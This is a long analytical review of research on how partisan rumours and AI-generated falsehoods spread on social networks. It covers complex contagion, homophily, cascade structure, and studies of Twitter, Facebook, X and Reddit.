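People may share a funny video after seeing it once, but they may want to hear a risky political claim from several friends before they repeat it. Sociologists call this need for repeated exposure from different people complex contagion. In simple contagion, each exposure has a separate chance of getting someone to share.

Clusters matter more for complex contagion. In a circle, for example, each person might have ties to the two nearest people on each side and take up a claim after hearing it from two contacts. If two neighbours start with the claim, the person next to them knows both and takes it up, then the next person does, and so on around the circle. A tie to someone on the far side doesn't spread the claim by itself, because that person hears it from only one contact.

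Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, simulates this kind of spread in networks of 100 people with an average of eight ties each. Twenty of them form a cluster, which Törnberg makes more closed by replacing some of its outside ties with ties between its members. The claim starts with one random member of the cluster and all of that person's contacts. Everyone else adopts it once the share of their contacts who hold it exceeds a threshold. A run counts as a success if the claim reaches more than half of the network.

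With a threshold of 27%, a person with eight contacts needs to hear the claim from three of them. In a network without a cluster, about 65% of the runs succeeded. The figure rose to more than 85% when 60% of the cluster's outside ties had moved inside, and it fell quickly once more than 70% had. The cluster helps the claim gain holders, but it needs enough outside ties for them to convince anyone else. Lowering the threshold inside the cluster, which made its members easier to convince, strengthened the effect, and the claim then spread best when the cluster was less closed.

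Part of the rise may come from how Törnberg built the clusters. Each outside tie that moves inside has two ends in the cluster instead of one, so at the 60% mark members have about 12 ties each, up from eight. The claim starts with one person and all of that person's contacts, so the starting group also grows, from about nine people to about 13. Keeping both numbers fixed would better isolate the effect of the cluster itself. Törnberg repeated the exercise on networks based on retweets between politicians in several countries and found a similar peak, but parties in those networks differ in many ways besides how closed they are.

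Where a claim starts also matters. Törnberg always starts the claim inside the cluster, but cites a proof by Easley and Kleinberg that clusters hinder claims that start outside, at least if everyone has the same number of contacts and success means reaching everyone.

The circle's advantage depends on the threshold being strict. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) let people occasionally take up a claim after hearing it from only one contact. They compared the circle with a network in which everyone keeps their two immediate neighbours but has random, mostly distant ties in place of the other two. In simulations with 1,000 people, the claim spread faster in the network with distant ties once the chance of taking it up from a single contact exceeded 0.0074 per round. Occasional uptake from one contact carries the claim past points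 where it would otherwise stall, and once enough people hold it, two distant ties will often lead to the same new person.

Eckles and colleagues point out that, in practice, adoption after one exposure is far from rare. In the studies they looked at, each additional adopter beyond the first multiplied the adoption rate by less than five. But they measured how fast a claim reaches everyone, whereas Törnberg measured how often it reaches a majority. They also set the threshold for adoption as a fixed number of contacts who hold the claim. If people go by the share of their contacts instead, an extra tie to someone who doesn't hold the claim can slow the claim's spread. The two results are compatible, but Törnberg's is a weaker basis for predictions about real rumours than the jump from 65% to 85% suggests.

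Political rumours may spread by complex contagion, in which people need several exposures before they share a claim, or by simple contagion, in which one exposure can be enough. *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) used coordinated bots to spread information on Twitter and found that complex contagion described the results better. Notarmuzi and colleagues found that a complex model was the better fit for about half of the labels they studied. Among the most popular hashtags, those about political controversies tended to fit the complex model, while those about music and television tended to fit the simple one. They inferred this from the timing of posts, without knowing which posts each person had seen. The review *Complex Contagions* (2017) reports that political hashtags behave like complex contagions, while hashtags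 about news from the mass media spread like simple ones. It also notes that share and retweet buttons make simple contagion easy, and about 65% of the rumour tweets in 2012 were retweets.

If political rumours spread as complex contagions, homophily matters even when both parties are equally receptive. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes simulations in which homophily made little difference to the reach of simple contagions but sharply increased that of complex ones. There is also some evidence from real rumours. Choi, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Propagation is Amplified by Echo Chambers in Social Media*, studied 125 rumours and found that those spread by members of echo chambers went further and faster. However, they defined an echo chamber as a group of users who had spread the same rumours. A rumour with thousands of spreaders is more likely to include such users than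 one with 20, even if they did nothing to help it spread.

### Averaging opinions and passing on news

Belief can also change gradually. Someone who hears October 19 from one friend and October 5 from another may become less sure of both dates. *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008) compares this kind of learning with simply passing on news, and finds that homophily affects the two very differently.

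In the averaging model, everyone starts with some confidence in a claim and, in each round, adopts the average confidence of their contacts. Suppose Dana's party is on average 80% confident that registration runs until October 19, the other party is on average 20% confident, and 90% of everyone's contacts are in their own party. After one round, average confidence is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74% in Dana's party and 26% in the other, so the gap has shrunk from 60 points to 48.

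For two equal groups, each round multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, the share of contacts inside the group (p) minus the share outside. With p = 0.9 the factor is 0.8, and a 60-point gap falls to about 6 points after ten rounds. With p = 0.6 the factor is 0.2, and the same gap falls to 2.4 points after two rounds. With even mixing (p = 0.5), it disappears in the first round.

Having more contacts doesn't speed up agreement if the mix of contacts stays the same. Golub and Jackson give the example of someone with nine friends of their own type and one of another. If that person's circle doubles to eighteen and two, still only 10% of the influence comes from the other type.

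If everyone who hears a piece of news tells all their contacts, the time it takes to reach a typical person depends on how many steps they are from the source. With d contacts each, news reaches roughly d people in one step, d² in two and d³ in three, so it takes about log n / log d steps to reach n people. For a million people with 100 contacts each, that is three steps. Homophily changes who hears early and who hears late, but in large networks it has almost no effect on the average number of steps. Golub and Jackson write that homophily has no effect "if messages are broadcast or sent via shortest paths".

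That result assumes that everyone passes the news on regardless of party. Golub and Jackson allow for people who pass it on only some of the time, which is like removing some ties at random, and homophily still doesn't matter. But if one party passes the claim on much more readily than the other, the removed ties are no longer random, and Jackson and López-Pintado's two growth factors apply again. The groups must also have some minimum contact, or the news will never cross between them.

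The result about averaging depends on people treating all their contacts alike and giving no lasting weight to their first opinion. In a variation in Golub and Jackson (2011), *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, people always give some weight to their initial beliefs, so the parties never fully agree. If that weight is 10%, the 60-point gap in the example settles at about 21 points with p = 0.9 and at 6 points with even mixing. Homophily therefore permanently increases the disagreement in this case, rather than only prolonging it.

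Golub and Jackson tested their predictions on more than 80 networks of high school friendships and found a good fit. The test examined how the processes would run on real networks, not how the students formed beliefs. As evidence that people do average, they cite an experiment by Chandrasekhar and colleagues in which repeated averaging described participants' learning better than more sophisticated rules did.

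The paper's opening example fits the model less well. In October 2004, 47% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats in a poll believed that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. By March 2006, the figures were 41% and 7%. The gap narrowed only slightly, as we would expect with strong homophily. If people had only been averaging one another's views, though, the Democrats' figure should have risen towards the Republicans', but it fell. Something outside the network, presumably the news, was reducing belief in the claim among both parties.

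An AI assistant would also be outside the network. Golub and Jackson use "broadcast" for a process in which everyone tells all their contacts, whereas an assistant answers many people directly. Every user is one step from the assistant, with no other users in between, so homophily among users can't affect who gets the answer. The foothold, the friendly audience and the cluster all work through ties between users, which a private answer doesn't use. This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that findings about partisan rumours carry over to AI assistants.

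Homophily could still matter afterwards, when users discuss the answer with friends. Golub and Jackson leave open how to add mass media to their model. In a simple version, everyone gives 10% weight in each round to an assistant that always answers October 19, and 90% to their friends. The population's average belief moves a tenth of the remaining way towards the assistant's answer in every round, however homophilous the friendships are. In this version, homophily only affects how long the parties' beliefs differ. If one party trusts the assistant more than the other, homophily also slows the population as a whole, because the more sceptical party hears less from the more trusting one. But everyone still ends up believing the wrong date as long as both parties give the assistant some weight.

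## What large studies of sharing found about reach and echo chambers

A false claim can reach a million people through one large account or through a long series of small ones. Ties between like-minded people matter mainly in the second case, so researchers have tried to measure which way real posts spread.

### Measuring the shape of a cascade

The size of a cascade is the number of people in it, and its depth is the number of steps in its longest chain. Depth is a poor guide to how most people got a post. If 10,000 people reshare a post directly from a celebrity, and one of those reshares leads to a chain of 12 more, the depth is 13 even though nearly everyone got the post directly from the celebrity.

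Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, used a measure that avoids this problem. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree. If n is the number of people and d(i, j) is the number of steps between persons i and j, then

v = (sum of d(i, j) over all i and j) / (n(n − 1)).

A cascade of 11 people contains 55 pairs. If one person reaches the other ten directly, ten pairs are one step apart and the other 45 are two steps apart, because the path between two resharers runs through the source. The average distance is (10 × 1 + 45 × 2) / 55, or about 1.8 steps. If the 11 people form a chain instead, ten pairs are one step apart, nine are two steps apart, and so on down to a single pair ten steps apart. These distances add up to 220, so the average is 4 steps.

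A pure broadcast scores 2 − 2/n, which stays below 2 however many people it reaches, while a chain scores (n + 1)/3, which has no upper limit. With 12 people resharing Dana's post, the tree scores 1.85 if all 12 got it from Dana, and 2.77 if three got it from her and each passed it to three more.

Structural virality averages the distance between all pairs of people in a cascade, not just their distances from the source, which helps reveal a broadcast that starts late. Suppose Dana's post passes through two friends to a television host, and 1,000 of the host's followers reshare it. The followers are four steps from Dana, but nearly every pair of people in the cascade is two steps apart, so structural virality is about 2.

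A small cascade can have a much higher structural virality than a large one. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) gives two examples of true stories on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. One cascade had 630 people and a structural virality of about 2, while the other had 102 people and a structural virality of about 7.1.

Goel and colleagues examined a billion cascades of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter, and found that structural virality was typically low, whatever the cascade's size. Bourbon and Murimi (2022), in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, quote the Goel team's surprise that even the largest cascades were, on average, mostly broadcasts. Very large cascades usually include an account with a large following.

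### True and false news on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known comparison of true and false stories. The researchers found Twitter replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply back to the original tweet, and collected that tweet's retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

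False stories spread further, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. These figures count people who tweeted or retweeted a story, because the data don't show who only saw it. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They never went deeper than ten steps, while some false ones went past 19. The differences were largest for political news.

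The people who spread false stories had fewer followers, tweeted less and were less often verified, so better connections can't explain why false stories spread further. After adjusting for such differences between the original posters, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally. False stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues think novelty encourages sharing, but don't claim to have proved it.

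"The Spread of True and False News Online" included a cascade only if someone had replied with a link to a fact-check, which might favour unusual cascades. To test this, the researchers had three students judge a separate set of 13,240 cascades that fact-checkers had not covered, and the results were nearly identical.

A bigger problem for judging total reach is that they compared cascades, and one story can have many. If 1,000 people independently tweet the same story, that makes 1,000 cascades. True stories were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, so a true story might reach as many people in total through many small cascades as a false one does through a few large ones. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, reused the data and had to set aside 84,221 cascades, about two thirds, because they had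 no retweets.

### Comparing cascades of the same size

Larger cascades are usually deeper and broader, with higher structural virality, simply because they contain more people. False cascades were larger, so they would have scored higher on these measures even if they had spread in the same way as true ones.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same Twitter data, matching each false cascade to a true one that reached the same number of people. Almost all the differences in shape and speed disappeared. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained after the same matching, so the method doesn't erase every difference.

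False stories still produce large cascades more often, as we would expect if each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. In other words, false news has a higher reproduction number (R).

In the slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul, Strogatz and Ugander explain why a higher R can change the size of cascades but not their shape at a given size. In a simplified version of their argument, everyone has two followers, and each follower reshares with probability q. If Dana starts a cascade that reaches exactly three people, including her, then two followers reshared and four didn't. The cascade is a broadcast if both of Dana's followers reshared, which can happen in one way. It is a chain if one of her followers reshared and then one of that person's followers did, which can happen in four ways. All five ways are equally likely, so 80% of three-person cascades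 are chains, whatever q is. Doubling q from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance of a three-person cascade from 8% to 10% and makes larger cascades much more common, but doesn't change that 80%.

In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander concludes from this result that warning users about stories that have come through long chains, or reducing the role of accounts with many followers, would slow true and false news equally. Ugander prefers measures that make people less likely to pass on false stories in particular, such as encouraging them to think about accuracy before they share.

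### Guessing who reshared from whom

To calculate structural virality, researchers need to know where each person got the post. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet, even if the user found it through a friend's retweet. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore inferred the path of each retweet from timing and from who followed whom.

DeVerna and colleagues tested how much such guesses matter. Their method gives every earlier poster in a cascade some probability of being the source of a retweet, based on how many followers they have and how recently they posted. The researcher chooses how much weight to give each factor.

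Suppose Dana, who has 400 followers, posted ten minutes ago, a friend with 100 followers reposted it one minute ago, and a third person reposts it now. Based on follower counts alone, there is an 80% chance that the third person got the post from Dana. Based on recency alone, the chance is 1%, using a typical setting in which the weight falls with the square of the time elapsed. If follower counts make up three quarters of the combined estimate, Dana is the likelier source, at 60%, and the tree looks like a broadcast. If they make up one quarter, Dana's chance is 21%, and the tree probably looks like a chain.

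DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt about 40,000 of the Twitter cascades under nine settings and compared them with the original reconstructions. In cascades of more than about 100 people, two reconstructions typically had less than a fifth of their links in common. Depth, breadth and structural virality differed significantly in 122 of 135 comparisons between methods.

Measuring a cascade's size doesn't require the inferred trees, because Twitter's data show who retweeted. The finding that false cascades were larger is therefore more reliable than any finding about their shape. That includes Juul and Ugander's finding, because they also used the inferred trees, and errors in those trees could have hidden a real difference in shape.

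### A billion posts on Facebook

Facebook records whose copy of a post a user reshares, which removes much of the guesswork about how the post spread. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, used these records for about 1.02 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. For privacy reasons, they could examine individual trees, which map a post's reshares, only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers working with Meta, Facebook's owner, had rated it or a matching post false. About 114,000 of the 12.1 million posts met this test, including one with 468,000 reshares which said that Kamala Harris supported abortion "right up to BIRTH".

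Most content spread mainly by broadcast from Pages, the accounts that celebrities, politicians and news outlets use. Pages started more than half of the large sharing trees, but ordinary users started 89% of the misinformation trees. The average Page had 17,956 followers, while the average user had 495 friends, and no user could have more than 5,000. A user's false post therefore had to be reshared through many more steps to reach as many people as a Page's post.

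Even among trees of equal size, misinformation went deeper and had higher structural virality. It also gathered fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly. Of the misinformation trees started by users, 2.7% reached 100,000 views, compared with 10.6% of those started by Pages.

González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's moderation is the most likely reason for the long chains. After a Page received two false ratings in 90 days, or a Group received three, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people. Users did not face the same penalties, so they could keep passing false posts to their friends. This explanation seems plausible, since people who want to spread a story would otherwise have no obvious reason to avoid the accounts with the largest audiences. But the policy was in force throughout the study, so the researchers had no earlier period for comparison. Facebook extended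 its penalties to users in 2021, and the researchers suggest checking whether the long chains then disappeared.

Moderation may also explain some of the slowness. Facebook reduced the visibility of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, so the rating that put a post in the misinformation group could also have slowed its spread.

Facebook took emergency measures around the election. Between July and the start of December, the number of new large misinformation trees fell by about 90%, compared with 30% for large trees of all kinds. Daily views of large misinformation trees dropped from about 50 million to almost none just before Election Day. González-Bailón and colleagues attribute this mainly to tighter moderation, because interest in politics should have been rising. But Meta didn't give them a full list of its measures, and they could not test this explanation directly.

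The Facebook and Twitter studies compared false posts with different things, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other on speed. Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories on Twitter with true stories that fact-checkers had examined. Only about 2,000 of the large Facebook trees were rated true, so González-Bailón and colleagues compared misinformation with everything else, including posts from Pages with millions of followers. After they adjusted for account type, topic and other features of each tree, misinformation trees were larger than similar trees, which is closer to the Twitter result. The extra size came from depth, which we would not expect from Juul and Ugander's result. Facebook's friend limit and its penalties for Pages could both help explain the greater depth.

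### The few accounts that do most of the sharing

González-Bailón and colleagues estimate that about 1% of Facebook users accounted for most reshares of misinformation. They based this on a panel of volunteers because the main data didn't identify users. People who shared misinformation tended to be older and more conservative. Sharing on Twitter may have been even more concentrated. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) cites research finding that 0.1% of users were responsible for nearly 80% of the fake news shared on the platform during the 2016 election, with a similar pattern in 2020.

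An average such as R doesn't show how unevenly people share. Suppose 1,000 people believe a claim, ten heavy sharers each pass it to 80 others, and the other 990 tell nobody. R is 0.8, but a claim that starts with one random believer has a 99% chance of not being passed on and a 1% chance of reaching 80 people at once. If an assistant gave 1,200 random people the same wrong date and 1% of them were heavy sharers, about 12 would be likely to spread it widely.

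*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that verified accounts were less than 6% of the accounts sharing vaccine content from low-credibility sources but accounted for about 34% of the retweets. This is compatible with the finding that spreaders of false news tend to have fewer followers, because a few prominent accounts can draw many of the retweets even when most spreaders have small followings.

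The 34% may be too high, though, if it credits the original poster with retweets that came through someone else. DeVerna and colleagues found this to be a serious problem in a sample of tweets from the 2022 midterms. When they rebuilt the retweet chains, the new list of the top 5% of accounts by influence overlapped with the original by only about 10%. Accounts in the middle of a chain were responsible for more of the spread than the raw data showed.

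*Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) ranks accounts by their potential to spread misinformation, and finds that resharing other people's posts is more common among lower-ranked accounts. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026) distinguishes influential people who post conspiracy theories from bots that amplify them. A platform can suspend the bots with little downside, but it has to weigh free expression before restricting a person.

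### Sharers in camps, readers with mixed feeds

There is good evidence that Facebook users cluster by outlook. *Dealing with digital misinformation* reports echo chambers among Italian and US users, based on what people liked, shared and commented on. *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers* found that people who mostly liked science pages tended to have friends who did too, and that the same was true of people who mostly liked conspiracy pages.

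*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises a much larger study, which tracked political news links among 208 million US Facebook users around the 2020 election. On average, the outlets conservatives saw had audiences 35 percentage points more conservative than the outlets liberals saw. News from Pages and Groups was more segregated than news from friends, probably because people choose Pages and Groups more for their politics.

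Most people's Facebook feeds were mixed. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured what US adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. Nyhan and colleagues also cite web-traffic studies suggesting that few Americans have heavily skewed news diets.

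These findings are compatible if we distinguish the people who share rumours from the people who read them. If 50 people on each side of a town shared political rumours, and nobody shared a rumour from the other side, a map of the sharers would show two separate camps. But if a typical reader followed three sharers from their own side and two from the other, and all five posted equally often, 40% of the rumours in the reader's feed would come from the other side.

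The 2012 rumours split cleanly along party lines among the people who shared them. DeVerna and colleagues found equally strong clustering in networks of reshares on Twitter and Bluesky. Modularity was about 0.9 whichever way they rebuilt the cascades, although the members of each cluster changed a lot. In the study of political news links on Facebook, the audiences for a link grew more segregated at each stage, from the people who could have seen it, to those who did see it, to those who clicked, commented or reshared. Research based on likes and shares therefore makes Facebook look more divided than it was for people who only read.

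Readers of misinformation may be more isolated than readers in general. According to Iyer, misinformation from Pages and Groups had audiences entirely on the political right. The median of 50.4% covers all content, including family photos, so we can infer little from it about the people who saw the misinformation.

### An experiment with fewer like-minded posts

Nyhan and colleagues also tested what happens when people see less from their own side. They recruited 23,377 Facebook users and, from September 24 to December 23, 2020, gave a randomly chosen group of them a feed that ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Posts from the other side rose only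 modestly, because most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources.

Surveys after the election showed no measurable effect on eight outcomes, including hostility towards the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

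Neither of two related experiments in Iyer's summary had a detectable effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which reduced the amount of political news and of content from untrustworthy sources. The other showed posts in chronological order, which increased the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds.

Three months may be too short to change views that people have held for years, especially during a bitter campaign. The participants could still watch television, visit other websites and talk to their friends. Meta's role may also matter. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had influenced the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

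The experiment is good evidence that a moderate cut in like-minded content does not quickly change minds, but it did not test whether homophily helps rumours spread. The participants were a tiny fraction of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users, and everyone else's feed stayed the same, so a rumour could still travel through the like-minded network around them. Testing the effect of homophily would require changing the feeds of whole communities and tracking the claims people pass on.

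### What has changed at X and Meta

The most important data in these studies are at least five years old, and the platforms now work differently.

| Finding | Data | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| False stories have larger cascades (Vosoughi and colleagues) | Twitter, 2006–2017 | At least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Misinformation moves slowly in long chains (González-Bailón and colleagues) | Facebook, 2020–21 | Penalties for repeated misinformation have also applied to users since 2021 |
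| About half of content is like-minded (Nyhan and colleagues) | Facebook, 2020 | Users spend only 17% of their Facebook time on friends' content |

The figures for today's feeds come from DeVerna and colleagues, who put the share of time spent on friends' content even lower on Instagram, at 7%. Apart from adverts, Facebook's feed in 2020 could show only posts from friends, Groups and accounts the user had chosen to follow. Meta also announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme, whose ratings defined misinformation in the 2020 data.

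Newer work covers parts of this. *Synthetic Politics* cites research from 2024 showing that X's recommendation algorithm amplifies political commentators and partisan influencers, so influence is probably still concentrated in a few accounts despite the change in feeds. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) measures the depth, breadth and structural virality of recent posts on X to study the effect of corrections, but it doesn't repeat the comparison of true and false news.

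The finding about long chains on Facebook seems the most likely to have changed, since the chains may have depended on a gap in the rules that Facebook has since narrowed. The clustering of sharers should be more durable, because people still choose what to repost. The effect on readers is harder to predict, because a feed that selects posts by interest could show people more from outside their circle of friends, or it could show them posts from like-minded strangers. González-Bailón and colleagues think broadcasting may become more important on newer platforms, but that it may also become more intertwined with peer-to-peer spread.

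## AI-generated falsehoods posted to partisan followers

If Dana posts a fake county clerk's notice made with an image generator, it differs from an ordinary rumour only in its source, so the results about homophily should hold as they do for a rumour Dana typed by hand. AI can still change the numbers that go into those results. A more striking picture might get more viewers to repost it, which would raise the reproduction number (R), and cheaper production might put more false posts into circulation.

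Posting more falsehoods affects their spread differently from making each one more likely to be reposted. Let R be the average number of further reposts that each post or repost leads to. If R is 0.8, a post gets 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 reposts in all. Doubling the number of posts doubles the total number of reposts. Raising R to 0.9 slightly more than doubles it, because each post then gets 9 reposts. If R is above 1, a single post can get more reposts in each round of sharing than in the last.

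### AI-made falsehoods on X

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs studied 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, all with a Community Note that raters had found helpful. They used a language model to identify posts that the notes described as AI-generated, and found 6,024 (7.33%). The table shows how much more attention these posts drew than the other misleading posts.

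| | Raw difference | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 40.2% more | 12.3% more |
| Reposts | 16.9% more | 15.9% more |
| Likes | 47.8% more | 19.3% more |

The adjustment covers topic, tone, the author's number of followers, media type and several other features. Media type matters because posts with pictures get more reposts anyway, and only 13% of the AI posts had no picture or video, compared with 30% of the others.

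The 15.9% gain in reposts could come from a much smaller increase in viewers' likelihood of reposting, because small differences in R add up over a cascade. If ordinary false posts have an R of 0.8 and get 4 reposts each, AI posts would need an R of only 0.82 to get 15.9% more, or 4.64. The view counts also suggest a small difference, since 15.9% more reposts on 12.3% more views is roughly 3% more reposts per view, though the two figures come from separate statistical models. In the raw figures, AI posts got about 17% fewer reposts per view. Viewers seem to have been about as willing to repost an AI-made falsehood as any other.

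Accounts that shared the AI posts had fewer followers than the others, averaging about 596,000 compared with 882,000. Both averages are large, although a few very large accounts probably pull them up. Drolsbach and colleagues also estimated each account's politics from the public figures it followed, on a scale from −1 (Democrat) to 1 (Republican). Accounts that shared AI posts averaged 0.274 and the others 0.192. The gap is only 4% of the scale, and the researchers could get these scores for just 27,985 posts. Both groups leaned right on average, so a switch to AI-made material doesn't seem to bring in a very different set of partisans.

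The language model that rated the posts also found the AI ones less believable, putting 77% of them in the lowest category, compared with 62% of the others. The model had been told that every post was flagged as misleading, and the followers weren't asked what they believed. Posts rated more believable drew fewer likes and views. That would make sense if people often share pictures because they are funny or make the other side look bad, whether or not they look real.

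### Posts that never got a note

The average post in this sample had about 2 million views and 1,400 reposts, far more than most false posts get. A post was included only if someone wrote a note on it and raters approved the note. If AI posts meet these conditions at a different rate from other posts, the comparison can be misleading.

Suppose 1,000 AI-made false posts and 1,000 non-AI false posts spread equally well. In each group, 900 posts get 100 reposts and 100 posts get 1,000. Half of the posts with 1,000 reposts get a helpful note in both groups. Among posts with 100 reposts, 10% of the non-AI posts get one but only 5% of the AI posts do, because AI fakes are harder to spot. In a sample of posts with helpful notes, the AI posts then average 574 reposts and the non-AI posts 421, a 36% gap even though the two full groups spread equally well.

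The bias could also run the other way. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that AI-made videos took longer to get their first note than real videos with false captions (a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1). Once AI videos had notes, though, raters agreed more often. The delay would keep small AI posts out of the sample, while the higher agreement would let more of them in.

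Chrysidis and colleagues used a looser filter. They included posts with any note that called them misleading, whether or not raters approved the note. This gave them about 66,000 pairs of notes and posts for images and 86,000 for videos, up to January 2026. They called a post viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies were in the top 1% for the month. For images, the AI share of viral posts was on average 1.56 times the AI share of all posts. For videos, it was 1.25 times. About 16% of the images were AI-made, so a factor of 1.56 would make AI images about a quarter of the viral ones.

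However, this score counts a like as much as a repost, and AI posts drew more likes relative to their reposts and replies than real pictures with false captions did. A like doesn't pass a claim to anyone's followers, although it may lead X's algorithm to show the post to more people. The factors of 1.56 and 1.25 therefore probably overstate how well AI images and videos spread from person to person.

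Looking for AI images directly avoids the problem with notes. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the election. It flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. In tests, the detector caught 78% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images. Those rates imply that about 6.6% of the images were AI-made and that about one in eight of the flagged images was real.

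The AI-generated images made up 7.9% of the images on X but got 0.5% of the views, and they drew fewer views than real images among both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. About half were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Defamatory and hateful images reached especially few people, but realistic fakes that could pass for news photographs reached more people than most other kinds of AI-generated political images.

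This is compatible with the results from X's notes because the comparisons were different. Livernoche and colleagues compared AI images with real ones, most of which were presumably not misleading, while the other two teams compared AI-made falsehoods with other falsehoods that had also received notes. Most AI images may get little attention while a few get a lot, and those few are the ones that attract notes.

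### Right-leaning accounts and AI images

Livernoche and colleagues found that 9.2% of the images from right-leaning accounts were AI-made, compared with 3.9% from left-leaning ones. Part of this gap comes from where people post. Most of the left-leaning posts were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare on both sides (1.7% for the right and 2.0% for the left). On X alone, the figures were 9.7% for the right and 6.5% for the left.

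The 2024 US campaign had a similar tilt for AI-made images but not for text. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Synthetic Politics*, ranked accounts by how many AI-made posts they had with many retweets. A score of 10, for example, meant that an account had 10 AI-made posts with at least 10 retweets each. Among the top 1% of accounts for images, 64 leaned right and 24 left. For text, 77 leaned right and 74 left.

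Chen and colleagues also estimated that 12% of the images and 1.4% of the texts were AI-made, but the figure for images may be much too high. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to detect AI images. When Chrysidis and colleagues tried a later OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, on images from X, it wrongly labelled 15% of the real ones as AI-made. If GPT-4o had made mistakes at that rate, it would have flagged more than 12% of the images even if none were AI-made. GPT-4o did much better in Chen and colleagues' own test, but that test used images from curated collections, which are easier to classify than what people post during a campaign.

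### Who passes the posts on

The 2012 rumours split into two camps because of who repeated them. To see whether AI-generated falsehoods do the same, researchers would need to know the politics of the people who repost them. Drolsbach and colleagues estimated only the politics of the original posters, and Chrysidis and colleagues didn't report anyone's. Livernoche and colleagues left reposts out of their data.

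*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) grouped 5,660 image posts into 1,804 cascades across five Reddit communities, including r/politics, r/conservative and r/conspiracy. Software classified whether each image was AI-made and whether each post title was misinformation. Cascades with both labels averaged 27 posts, compared with 5.1 for AI images alone and 2.6 for misinformation alone.

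The size of this gap is hard to trust. The software used to detect misinformation agreed with human judgement only about 80% of the time, and a long cascade has more titles it might wrongly flag. Long cascades may therefore be more likely to get both labels, regardless of why they are long.

The shapes of the cascades are even less informative. Reddit has no follower network to show where a person found an image, so when Chauhan and colleagues didn't know the source of a post, they linked it to the one just before it in time. This turns almost any cascade into a chain. If 26 people had all copied an image from the same original, most of them would still have been recorded as a chain. In every category, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single line of posts.

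Cascades with both labels reached an average of 1.106 communities, and the rest averaged 1.009 or less, so images almost never left the community where they started. This is consistent with AI-made falsehoods staying among like-minded people, but Reddit communities don't correspond to political parties. Members of r/politics may disagree with one another, and an image posted only in r/conservative can still reach people who also read r/conspiracy.

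None of these studies measured spread within and between partisan groups. Researchers could apply Drolsbach and colleagues' method for estimating political leaning to reposters, then compare AI-made and other falsehoods in cascades of the same size. They would most likely find the familiar partisan split, since the followers are the same people. Entertainment, which was the topic of 19% of the AI posts with notes and 10% of the others, could be an exception. If members of both parties enjoy a fake picture equally, homophily shouldn't affect whether it spreads widely.

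### Whether more falsehoods means more spread

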